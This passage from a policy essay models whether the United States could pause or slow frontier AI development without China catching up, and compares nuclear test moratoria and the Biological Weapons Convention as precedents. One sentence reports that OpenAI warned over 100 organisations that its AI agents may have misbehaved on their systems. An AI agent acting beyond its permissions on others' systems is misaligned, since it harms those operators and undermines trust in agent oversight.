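When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly this speed. As it shrinks, diffusion slows down while the follower's own research continues. If the gap is G₀ at the halt, then after t months it is

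G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

The ratio u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt.

Suppose the gap is 100 units and the follower is six months behind, matching the leader's pace of 16.7 units a month. Diffusion supplies 13.3 units a month and the follower's own research 3.4, so u, the ratio of the two, is about 3.9. Six months after the leader halts, the follower has closed 69 units, but its speed has fallen to 7.5 units a month, and it needs another six months to close the remaining 31. A leader that halts with a six-month lead therefore has about 12 months before the follower catches up, twice what Amodei's budget allows. With the same mix of diffusion and research, leads of four and nine months would last about 8 and 18 months.

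The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption, however. Gan took both it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, then calculated that the two are consistent if diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the follower's initial progress. With the same catch-up time, a four-month lag would require 94 percent and an eight-month lag 58 percent. Nobody has measured the real share. *America First*, a newsletter essay from the summer of 2026, cites a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech and suggests that slowing American laboratories would probably slow open models elsewhere too, but its author is unsure how confident Leech would be in his figures.

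Gan's baseline also gives the follower very little research capacity of its own. At equal capability, the follower would advance at 13 percent of the leader's speed, as fast as the leader would with 1.7 percent of its compute. Gan also models stronger followers, all of which are six months behind the leader and matching its speed when it halts.

| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Share of its initial progress from diffusion | Months to catch a halted leader |
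|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 |
| 71% | 0% | 6.0 |

Parrack's compute figures suggest that China belongs lower in this table than Gan's baseline puts it. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, and Parrack makes nearly the same assumption when he converts 3.5 times the compute into about 1.9 times the speed. A Chinese laboratory would then work at roughly half the speed of an American one, or a third if the national compute ratio of nine to one is used instead. Interpolating between the table's rows gives the United States between 7 and 8.5 months. Smuggled chips count toward China's own research speed, even though they come from abroad, because China can keep using them for research after the leader has stopped.

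### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that keeps moving at a steady speed v has an easier task. The gap then tends towards

(v − a)/δ.

The leader stays ahead as long as its speed (v) is at least as high as the speed of the follower's own research (a). In the example above, that threshold is 3.4 units a month, about a fifth of the leader's earlier speed.

A leader that slows down still loses some of its safety margin. If it slows to half its earlier speed, the gap shrinks towards 37 units. If it then had to stop completely, for example after a serious accident, the follower would catch up in less than seven months instead of 12. At the threshold, the gap shrinks towards zero, leaving the leader nominally ahead but with almost no time to react.

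In the full version of the model, research speeds up as AI takes over more of the work. A leader at full speed spends half of its compute on capability research, and it can cut that share to about 0.86 percent without ever losing the lead. The minimum is this low because the follower is so weak. If Chinese research capacity matches Parrack's compute ratios, the same formula gives a minimum of about 6 percent using the national ratio and 14 percent using the ratio between laboratories. Even a cut to 14 percent would be a drastic slowdown by current standards.

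### A lone pause and a joint pause

Gan's most surprising result is that a pause by the leader alone reduces the danger almost as much as a joint pause. His scenario begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. If both countries race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent. It falls to 29 percent if the leader pauses alone for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, and to 27 percent if both countries pause for those 12 months.

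The lone pause does nearly as well because the leader causes most of the danger in this scenario. Of the 80 percentage points of risk in the race, 67 come from the leader's AI and 13 from the follower's. After the lone pause, the leader's AI accounts for 19 and the follower's for 10. The follower spends the year catching up to a level the leader has already reached, where systems are still relatively safe. Meanwhile the leader moves its research compute to safety work, and by Gan's formulas a year of this reduces the danger at every later level by almost 90 percent. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, this is strong evidence against the claim that a lone pause leaves the danger unchanged. If the leader pauses for the same 12 months but uses the compute to serve customers, the risk falls only to 71 percent.

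A joint pause can last longer than a unilateral one. If the leader pauses alone for more than 12 months, the follower overtakes it. A joint pause of 24 months reduces the risk to 7 percent, and one of 36 months reduces it to 2.3 percent. Amodei said that an extra year or two would be valuable, but the United States could gain at most one year by pausing alone.

All of these figures depend on Gan's assumption that the first country to complete the transition ends the danger from both, for example by intervening to stop the other's programme. He calls this "a substantive termination assumption, not a result of the model". If each country instead carries on until it finishes, the chance of catastrophe is 94 percent with a lone pause and 99 percent with a race. A 24-month joint pause then leaves a risk of 79 percent, up from 7 percent under Gan's assumption. His assumption seems a strong one,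 because the United States would have to be willing and able to shut down a rival nuclear power's AI projects very soon after it wins.

The follower's knowledge of safety then matters much more. If the follower's safety research were as productive as the leader's normal programme, the risk after a lone pause would be 62 percent rather than 94 percent. If the follower kept its usual programme and also adopted half of the leader's progress on safety, the risk would be 47 percent.

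The pace of AI development also affects the risk. If the transition takes 36 months instead of 18, the risk of catastrophe is 87 percent with racing, 49 percent with the best-timed lone pause, and 10 percent with a joint pause of 36 months. Gan treats these numbers as illustrations, and the figure for an unrestrained race comes from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, so the comparison between policies is more useful than any single figure.

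### Rules that slow the leader at the wrong time

Some ways of slowing down increase global risk. The table shows this risk in Gan's model when the leader adopts each policy and the follower keeps racing.

| The leader's policy | If the first to finish ends the danger | If both carry on to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pause for 12 months and do safety research | 29% | 94% |
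| Spend 5% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Race, but raise safety research to 25% of compute at customers' expense | 57% | 99% |
| Slow down to keep the monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Do research only with models from some months earlier | 87% | 97% |

The risk ceiling and the rule about older models both reduce the danger from the leader's own systems. Without a foreign rival, the ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 65 percent, and the rule about older models lowers it to 68 percent. Both fail globally because they slow the leader mainly at the end. Three quarters of the danger lies in the second half of the capability scale, which a leader at full speed crosses in about three months. When either rule lengthens that period, the follower catches up with systems that are highly capable but less carefully built.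 The follower's share of the risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47 under the ceiling and to 36 under the rule about older models. A fixed limit on research, by contrast, spreads the delay over the whole period, including the early months when the systems are less dangerous.

The waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law closely resembles the rule about older models, and his proposal to hold back models that outrun their safeguards partly resembles the risk ceiling. The cap on research compute that Lifland prefers is close to the fixed limit. Gan's results therefore favour Lifland, but they aren't independent support, since many of the inputs come from Lifland's organisation. The results show that a law can make American AI safer while making the world more dangerous, if it applies to one country and takes effect late. They don't show that Amodei's law would raise the risk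 by seven points, because the effect depends on the length of the lag and on how quickly China could catch up.

The leader can also pause for longer if it slows the follower. In Gan's calculations, halving diffusion extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and a lone pause that uses the extra time lowers the risk from 29 to 18 percent. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip restrictions might do, extends the catch-up time to 13.3 months and lowers the risk to 24 percent. Gan doesn't include the cost of either measure. On these numbers, preventing theft and distillation deserves at least as much attention as restricting hardware.

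### Whether the United States can afford it

Parrack reaches a favourable answer with a different argument. He argues that the United States can slow its AI research, while continuing to deploy AI, without falling behind, because its real advantage is several years' worth of compute rather than a few months of research. More compute allows more experiments and more AI researchers to run in parallel, so even if the United States had used up its research lead by working on safety and security, it could still match China's research speed with a fraction of its own chips. It could also use twice as much compute as China for research, gradually extend its lead again, and keep the rest for other uses.

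A country can also use compute to run AI systems in its economy and armed forces. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If each spends half a unit on research, the United States has 8.5 units left for deployment and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. Parrack argues that even with models of equal quality, the United States could field several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. Bauschard's objection applies here too, because AI workers do not supply the factories, minerals and energy that a country needs to build drones.

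Parrack also doubts that pacing would slow American laboratories much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved on their systems. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. It would also give American laboratories time to protect their models from espionage. Without that protection, he points out, China could close much of the gap overnight by stealing a model.

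He considers three ways the argument might fail. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies could not, which is a serious possibility given the obstacles in competition law. If one American laboratory held a quarter of the country's compute, it would have only 2.25 times as much as a pooled Chinese programme, and by the square-root rule it would work 1.5 times as fast. That is still an advantage, but a small one for a laboratory that intends to slow down.

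Export controls might also fail while the United States was holding back. This would be more damaging than losing a few months in model quality, because the whole case depends on the compute ratio. A government that adopted Parrack's plan would have to monitor Chinese chip supplies at least as closely as Chinese models.

Finally, the United States might misjudge China's progress and accidentally let it pull ahead. In Gan's baseline, even if the leader stands still for 36 months and the follower overtakes it, the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6, because the follower can no longer copy anyone and its own research is slow. But a follower with half the leader's research speed would be much harder to overtake again. Even a temporary Chinese lead could matter if China could use it for a cyberattack before the United States recovered.

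### The view that a slowdown is a gift to China

Many American critics reject even a modest slowdown. Fortune (2026) describes a "long held belief" that a pause would hand China an advantage, and Leavy (2026) makes a recent version of this argument in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. He sees two ways to win the AI race, reaching superintelligence first or providing the open-weight model on which everyone else builds, and he believes Amodei's plan threatens both. Inspectors and tests before release would delay the leading laboratories. The plan also leaves little room for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after publication. Leavy argues that China is already ahead in open-weight models, since users downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months.

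But China gained that position while American companies were racing, mainly because the leading ones chose not to publish their best models. A faster pace would not change that choice. The two goals also conflict, because a company that publishes its best model gives Chinese developers something to copy, which shortens the lead that Leavy wants to protect.

His argument about superintelligence is stronger, especially if the lead is closer to four months than nine and Chinese laboratories depend less on American work than Gan assumes. But the size of the slowdown matters, because a delay of a few weeks would help China less than a halt of two years. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would reduce the United States' advantage by about 1 to 2 percent, and notes that most people who want a complete pause want China to join it.

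### Pausing first as a signal

The AI Futures Project agrees that the American lead is short, but concludes that the United States should use it to start negotiations. Lifland's plan is for the United States to pause first, then negotiate, and look for ways to slow China down if the talks fail.

Gan's formulas put rough limits on this plan. In the example with a six-month lead, the United States could pause for six months and still have six more months before China caught up. If talks failed, it could resume at slightly more than a fifth of its earlier speed and stay ahead. If China's programme were stronger, the United States would have to resume sooner and move faster. Negotiators would need a good estimate of how fast China can advance without American help, and they can't get one from either side's public models.

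China would also have to believe the signal. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months while research is paused, so after a year the leader restarts with four times as much. A Chinese official who saw American data centres being built throughout the pause could reasonably suspect that the United States was preparing for a sprint. Halting construction would be more convincing but would give up some of the advantage that makes a lone pause feasible.

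China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by dismissing the calls for pacing as "fearmongering" (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). This response is a poor test of Lifland's plan because no American pause accompanied the essay. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei had also asked Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Chinese readers could easily see the proposal as a request to slow down China.

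Singer, who studies technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks China's position may change as Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. If he is right, a pause would work better as a signal after Chinese laboratories had seen such evidence. An American pause could speed this up if researchers used the time to publish what they learned about dangerous behaviour and how to prevent it. In August IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended that the two governments use their AI dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures, which could begin before either side stopped.

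Racing to a large American lead might also provoke the attack that the lead was meant to deter. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Gan's model leaves out this danger, so it may understate the benefit of pausing alone, at least while China believes the pause is real.

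## Nuclear test moratoria: pauses agreed and pauses taken alone

Lifland's plan for AI, in which one country stops first and then asks its rival to join, has precedents in nuclear testing. The Soviet Union stopped testing on its own in 1958 and again in 1985. The United States followed within months in 1958 but declined to in 1985. The United States has refrained from nuclear explosions since 1992, although no treaty in force requires it to, and the other major nuclear powers have stopped too. A test moratorium lets a country keep its existing weapons but makes it hard to develop better ones, so it restrains progress in a technology rather than possession of it, as an AI pause would.

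### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had called for a test ban for several years, announced that it was halting its own tests. Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003) recounts that this put Washington under great political pressure, because fallout from atmospheric tests had frightened people around the world. President Eisenhower first wanted to know whether a ban could be verified. Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of talks on 31 October if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same.

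Each government declared its own suspension without signing an agreement. Nobody built the control posts, and no inspector visited a test site. All three powers rushed through a final round of tests in September and October, and the Soviet Union kept testing for a few days after the talks opened. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower declared that these Soviet tests freed the United States from its offer, but that it would continue its suspension "for the time being". Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had agreed to the date for the talks but not to a moratorium, so it is debatable whether he broke one. After the last Soviet test, none of the three powers conducted another for almost three years. Eisenhower's patience probably saved the pause, since a rule of automatic retaliation would have ended it in its first week.

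By late 1959 the talks had produced no treaty, and the case for the pause was weakening in Washington. That December, American officials recalled in the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* that the scientists in Geneva had based their assessment of underground test monitoring largely on a single explosion. New American data suggested that tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. The data were misleading, according to Burr and Montford, but they helped opponents of a ban. Time reported that Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, wanted to resume underground testing so that the country would not fall behind.

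On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower announced that the moratorium would lapse at the end of the year and that the United States considered itself "free to resume nuclear weapons testing" (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*). He promised to give notice before any test and said that laboratory work on weapons would continue.

From January 1960 the pause depended only on each side's belief that the other was still keeping it. France, an American ally that had never joined the pause, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. On 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It set off the first bomb two days later and more than 40 in about two months, most of them in the atmosphere.

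### The charge of secret preparation

In a March 1962 broadcast address, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (The White House, 1962), President Kennedy accused Moscow of secretly preparing its 1961 test series for many months while American and British negotiators bargained in good faith. American intelligence supported the claim of long preparation. In the State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), an estimate from the first week of the series, analysts placed the decision to test in late July but judged that contingency work at the test sites had gone on for many months. Herbert Scoville of the CIA, in a discussion printed in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, dated the logistics to the spring of 1961 and the design work to 1958, when the pause began.

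On the rival view, the moratorium was already weak by 1961. An essayist in Project Syndicate called it fragile from the start and said weapons establishments were pushing hard to resume testing. Its unwritten terms did not forbid preparation, and some Americans wanted to prepare too. In April 1961 a weapons laboratory in California asked to install cables and instruments at the Nevada test site so that it would be ready to test. An official at the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, refused because the moment was too sensitive. The intelligence analysts also thought that in the spring Soviet leaders had expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. If so, each side was preparing for the other to defect, and cooperation in an assurance game can break down this way even when nobody wants to cheat.

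But Khrushchev had warned in 1960, after Eisenhower's statement, that if any nation broke the moratorium others would be "forced to take the same road", so he evidently thought the moratorium still held. The United States had promised notice and had not tested in the 20 months since it declared itself free to do so, whereas Moscow gave two days' notice of a series it had spent months arranging. There is therefore a fairly strong case that Moscow exploited the pause, but only a weak one that it broke an agreement.

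Kennedy conceded that the tests had not given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority, but he expected its laboratories to draw on the data for two or three years. Fourteen of the explosions were between one and five megatons, which raised the Soviet total in that range from 16 to 30. The United States had conducted 20 before the moratorium. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September in his *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* (1961), and they began in the middle of the month. But the United States could not begin atmospheric tests until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union had resumed testing and more than five months after the Soviet series had ended.

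Kennedy carried out the threat to resume testing, but it had not deterred Moscow. The threat had little force because Soviet leaders had recently expected the United States to resume whatever they did, and they wanted to look tough in the Berlin crisis. Kennedy admitted that an exchange of test series was very risky in the long run, but he judged it riskier to refrain while others tested. *Kennedy Prefers Treaty To Tests*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, quotes him as calling such restraint "the greater risk".

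### The safeguards of the 1963 treaty

After this experience Kennedy ruled out any further moratorium without inspection. Some people had suggested another informal pause during which the United States would stay constantly ready to test, but he told the country that his government had studied this and found it "impossible of execution". He argued that in a free society, first-rate scientists won't concentrate on an experiment that may never take place, and large laboratories can't stay alert while they wait for another country to break an agreement. He did accept a short version in January 1963, when his *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963) put off tests during talks but kept the "capability and readiness" to resume at any time.

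Negotiations for a complete ban failed over how many inspections to allow and how to conduct them. The United States had first asked for 20 a year, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, but Khrushchev would accept only two or three. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Inspections under an AI pause could similarly reveal that a country is behind in AI.

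The three governments settled for a ban that they could check from a distance. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 5 August 1963 forbade tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Kennedy still had to win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, who could have sunk the treaty in the Senate. They believed that only energetic testing would preserve American superiority, and they gave their approval in return for four safeguards:

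- a vigorous programme of underground tests,
- modern weapons laboratories able to attract and keep good scientists,
- the facilities and resources to restart tests in the atmosphere promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty or national security required it, and
- better means of detecting violations.

A defector's head start is roughly the time the others need to notice plus the time they need to restart. Moscow announced its tests in 1961, so the Soviet head start came entirely from the months the United States needed to prepare. The safeguards were meant to shorten both the time to notice and the time to restart. They also addressed Kennedy's objection to standing by, because the scientists who would have to restart atmospheric tests could work on real underground explosions.

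The United States kept its threat to resume atmospheric testing credible by continuing to test underground, so the arms race went on. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers to develop nuclear weapons, because it made underground tests routine. A threat to restart AI development if inspectors find cheating would raise the same problem. Developers could stay ready to restart by keeping their best teams on nearly the same research, but then they would hardly have paused.

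It is hard to tell how much the safeguards deterred cheating. Neither superpower resumed testing in the atmosphere, but both could get much of what they wanted from underground tests, so they had little temptation to cheat. The safeguards also did not restrain France and China, which refused to join the treaty and tested in the atmosphere for years. Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow to sound out Khrushchev about joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev did not take up the idea.

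Readiness to resume testing can also alarm the other side, because it looks much like preparation to cheat. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, worried most that a treaty would not stop the Soviet Union from preparing another test series. The third American safeguard called for the same kind of preparation. But the United States announced its preparations and tied their use to a Soviet violation or a pressing security need, which gave Moscow some idea of what would prompt new American tests.

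### The Soviet pause of 1985 to 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the 40th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration kept testing, saying it needed explosions to keep its weapons effective. Gorbachev still extended the pause several times. A Soviet official counted 26 American tests during the pause, four of them unannounced, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Test Not Part of Series*. In December 1986 Soviet officials drew up a plan to resume testing after the first American test of 1987, recorded in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986). The United States tested in early February, and the Soviet Union did so before the end of the month.

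After about 19 months without a test, the Soviet Union quickly made up for some of the tests it had missed. By mid-September it had carried out 16, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*. That was more than two a month, compared with an American rate of about one and a half during the pause. The Soviet Union could also tolerate the delay because each side had thousands of warheads, and no American test was likely to make the Soviet ones useless. An AI developer that stopped for 19 months while its rivals continued would have much more to fear, at least if capability still rose as fast as it did in 2026.

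The Soviet pause failed to get the United States to stop testing. By the end, Gorbachev was offering to refrain for as long as the United States did, so the penalty for an American test was a Soviet one. A threat to resume testing works only against a rival that values the pause, and the Reagan administration preferred both sides testing to neither testing.

The better argument for Gorbachev's pause concerns monitoring. In October 1985, two months after the pause began, the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that Moscow would let foreigners place seismometers around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Cochran, then at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, remembers the offer as an astonishing reversal of Soviet secrecy. Under a 1986 agreement between the group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences,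 American and Soviet scientists installed American equipment at three places near the site. Americans staffed one station and Soviet scientists the other two, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*.

Khrushchev had resisted even a handful of inspections, so this was a large concession, but it was revocable. Before the Soviet Union resumed testing, it told the monitors to switch off their equipment for at least three days, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, *Soviets to resume N-testing*. The stations could therefore confirm that a pause was holding, but they could not measure the explosions that ended it. The order to switch off the equipment still gave some warning before the test.

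In September 1987 the two governments agreed to begin full-scale talks on testing by December, centred on verification. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 they ratified the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests that they had signed in 1974. The pause probably helped, since it gave the foreign scientists something to verify and gave Moscow a reason to let them in. But Gorbachev was opening up Soviet society in many other ways, and he might have admitted monitors without it. The Soviet leadership also used the project for publicity, ordering a newspaper interview and a television report from one of the stations.

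### The American moratorium since 1992

The next pauses were more successful. A strong protest movement in Kazakhstan had made tests there politically difficult, and the Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990 on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium in 1991, and the United States stopped testing in 1992. Lewis, an arms control specialist, credits Gorbachev's moratorium with leading to negotiations on a complete ban. Congress imposed the American pause through a law that also banned all US tests after September 1996 unless another country tested, so the threat to resume was part of the law.

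The other nuclear states stopped over a much longer period.

| State | Last known nuclear test |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1990 |
| United Kingdom | 1991 |
| United States | 1992 |
| France | 1996 |
| China | 1996 |
| India and Pakistan | 1998 |
| North Korea | 2017 |

Britain had little choice but to pause when the United States did, because it tested at the American site in Nevada. Hall recalls in *30 years later* (2026) that France and China both insisted on a few final tests while diplomats were negotiating the ban. The United States did not respond with tests of its own. It could wait because it had already conducted more than 1,000 explosions and neither country was close to overtaking it.

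The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 1996, forbids all nuclear explosions. It has 188 signatories but is not in force because nine of the states that must ratify it have not done so, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). China and the United States have never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Signatories nevertheless have a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. In 2016 the five permanent members of the Security Council stated that any nuclear test would defeat that purpose, according to campaigners in the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). The treaty's monitoring network is already operating, but nobody can order an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force.

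The pause has lasted more than 30 years on a weak legal footing, largely because it suits the United States, which has the most test data. If the United States tested, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge, experts told Losey (2025) in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US*. The threat that failed against Reagan therefore has some force now, because Washington has more to lose from Chinese and Russian tests than it would gain from its own. The United States also keeps its weapons in service using computer simulations and laboratory experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. This work preserves some of the expertise that Kennedy thought a pause would destroy, but not the ability to restart quickly. American planners have long assumed that a fully instrumented test would take two to three years to prepare.

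Test moratoria are hardest to verify when the explosions are small. The United States accuses China of a test in June 2020 with a force of about ten tons, 500 times smaller than the five-kiloton explosions that the Geneva scientists discussed in 1958, but the monitoring data are inconclusive. A country can learn far less from an explosion of that size than from a full test, so the cheating that is hardest to detect is generally also the least useful. An AI pause may lack this advantage, because a small secret team could find a method that makes large computers far more productive.

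Even an unproven charge can endanger a pause. In late October 2025 President Trump, who accused Russia and China of testing, said he had ordered the United States to test its own nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". Fortune (2025) reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright soon said these would be "noncritical explosions", which test a weapon's other parts without a nuclear blast. CNN reported that energy officials tried to talk the White House out of explosive tests. Russia and China deny testing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). RT reported in *Захарова* (2026) that the Russian foreign ministry called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium in September 2026 but said Russia was still observing the moratorium.

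By November 2026 no American nuclear explosion had followed, but American officials had hardened their language. The US mission to the UN called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Eisenhower had continued his pause in 1958 even after undisputed Soviet explosions. If a government instead resumed testing after any suspicious event, and each year brought a 5 percent chance of an event that monitors could not explain, its pause would have only a 36 percent chance of lasting 20 years, even if nobody cheated.

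Better evidence of whether countries are testing would make the threat to resume testing less dangerous. In May 2026 France, Britain and the United States proposed talks with Russia and China on ways to detect tests of any size. On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons laboratories, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA 2026). CNN reported in October that the United States had discussed exchanging visits to test sites with China, and that China had proposed exchanging visits to weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied making any such proposal.

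## The Biological Weapons Convention: cheating that went unpunished

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons. He asked for nothing in return, whereas the Soviet Union hoped that its nuclear test moratoria of 1958 and 1985 would get the United States to stop testing too. The United States destroyed its biological weapons stocks in 1971 and 1972, converted the facilities that had made them, and kept only defensive research, such as work on vaccines.

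Nixon said publicly that biological weapons had massive, unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable effects, and that they could set off worldwide epidemics. His officials also had practical reasons for giving them up. Germs act slowly and depend on the weather, so commanders had little use for them, and the United States could deter or answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. By continuing its work, the United States might also have shown poorer countries how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

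By this reasoning, the United States was better off without biological weapons whether or not the Soviet Union kept its own, so it faced no prisoner's dilemma. A leading AI developer is in a different position as long as its most capable models bring it money and influence. But the more it fears losing control of those models, the closer its position comes to Nixon's.

### A treaty without inspectors

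Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed this until 1971. The two superpowers then negotiated the final text and removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a statement to the US Congress (Leitenberg, 2014). Governments signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or transfer biological weapons.

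A government that suspects a violation can consult the other country or complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. But the Soviet Union was a permanent member and could veto the Council's decisions, including a decision to investigate. The convention also sets no penalty. Each government therefore had to rely on its own intelligence services to detect cheating and on its own foreign policy to punish it.

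### Why the Soviet Union cheated

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. At the end of 1971, a little over three months before it signed the convention, its Communist Party leadership approved a massive expansion of the programme, according to Leitenberg. The programme grew to include 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, spread across three ministries and a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its peak it employed 25,000 to 32,000 people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons*. At least seven or eight factories stood ready to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order, so the Soviet Union had the means for a breakout even when its stocks were small.

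The expansion was not inevitable. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how the programme had stalled by the late 1960s and some officers wanted to close it because nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Nixon's officials had reasoned similarly. But the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a scientific adviser to the Soviet leadership, wanted money to modernise Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological weapons, became his ally.

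Much of the benefit of cheating therefore went to Soviet scientists and officers, who would not have suffered most from foreign sanctions. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and his colleagues left most military decisions to the defence ministry. To deter cheating, a foreign threat would have had to worry the ministry's officials, or worry Brezhnev enough for him to overrule them.

Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision, including that the programme could probably be kept secret. Soviet officials classified it more strictly than the nuclear programme, and few people even on the General Staff knew of it. The large civilian biotechnology industry provided a cover story. American intelligence on the programme in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value", according to a passage quoted in FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

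The KGB, the Soviet security service, also told scientists in the programme's secret laboratories that the United States was cheating by continuing its work on biological weapons, and that their country had to match it. Reporters had watched the United States destroy its weapons, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, but he complained that the visit was superficial. Advocates of the Soviet programme could claim that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies, and a tour of an empty building could not disprove that. Similarly, an inspector who finds an idle data centre during an AI pause cannot rule out that the work has moved elsewhere.

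The FBI and the US Army had been feeding false information to Soviet intelligence since 1965, and after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to report that a secret American programme continued. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Some writers suspect that the false reports encouraged the Soviet expansion. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concludes that the reports did not affect the decision. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence would have known the truth, although the officials who relied on their reports may not have. Some Soviet officials may therefore have sincerely believed that they were responding to American cheating, though those with the best information probably knew that their own side was the one cheating.

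### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 68 people. Both the Soviet Union and the United States had tried to turn the disease into a weapon. News of the deaths reached the West slowly, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified American documents. A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt printed a vague report in October. That month the CIA knew of a suspected weapons installation in the city but judged the evidence too weak to link the installation to the deaths.

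Early in 1980, after more detailed press reports appeared, American analysts looked again at satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19. In a memorandum from about that time, the CIA called the evidence circumstantial but compelling. The United States had taken almost a year to become confident about an accident that killed dozens of people in a large city.

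The Soviet government blamed tainted meat and kept investigators out. The meat explanation was hard to dismiss because anthrax occurs naturally in the region and vets had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, examined the CIA's evidence at the agency's request and doubted that an airborne release had caused the deaths. Other scientists pointed out that even a release would not prove a violation, since the convention allows defensive research.

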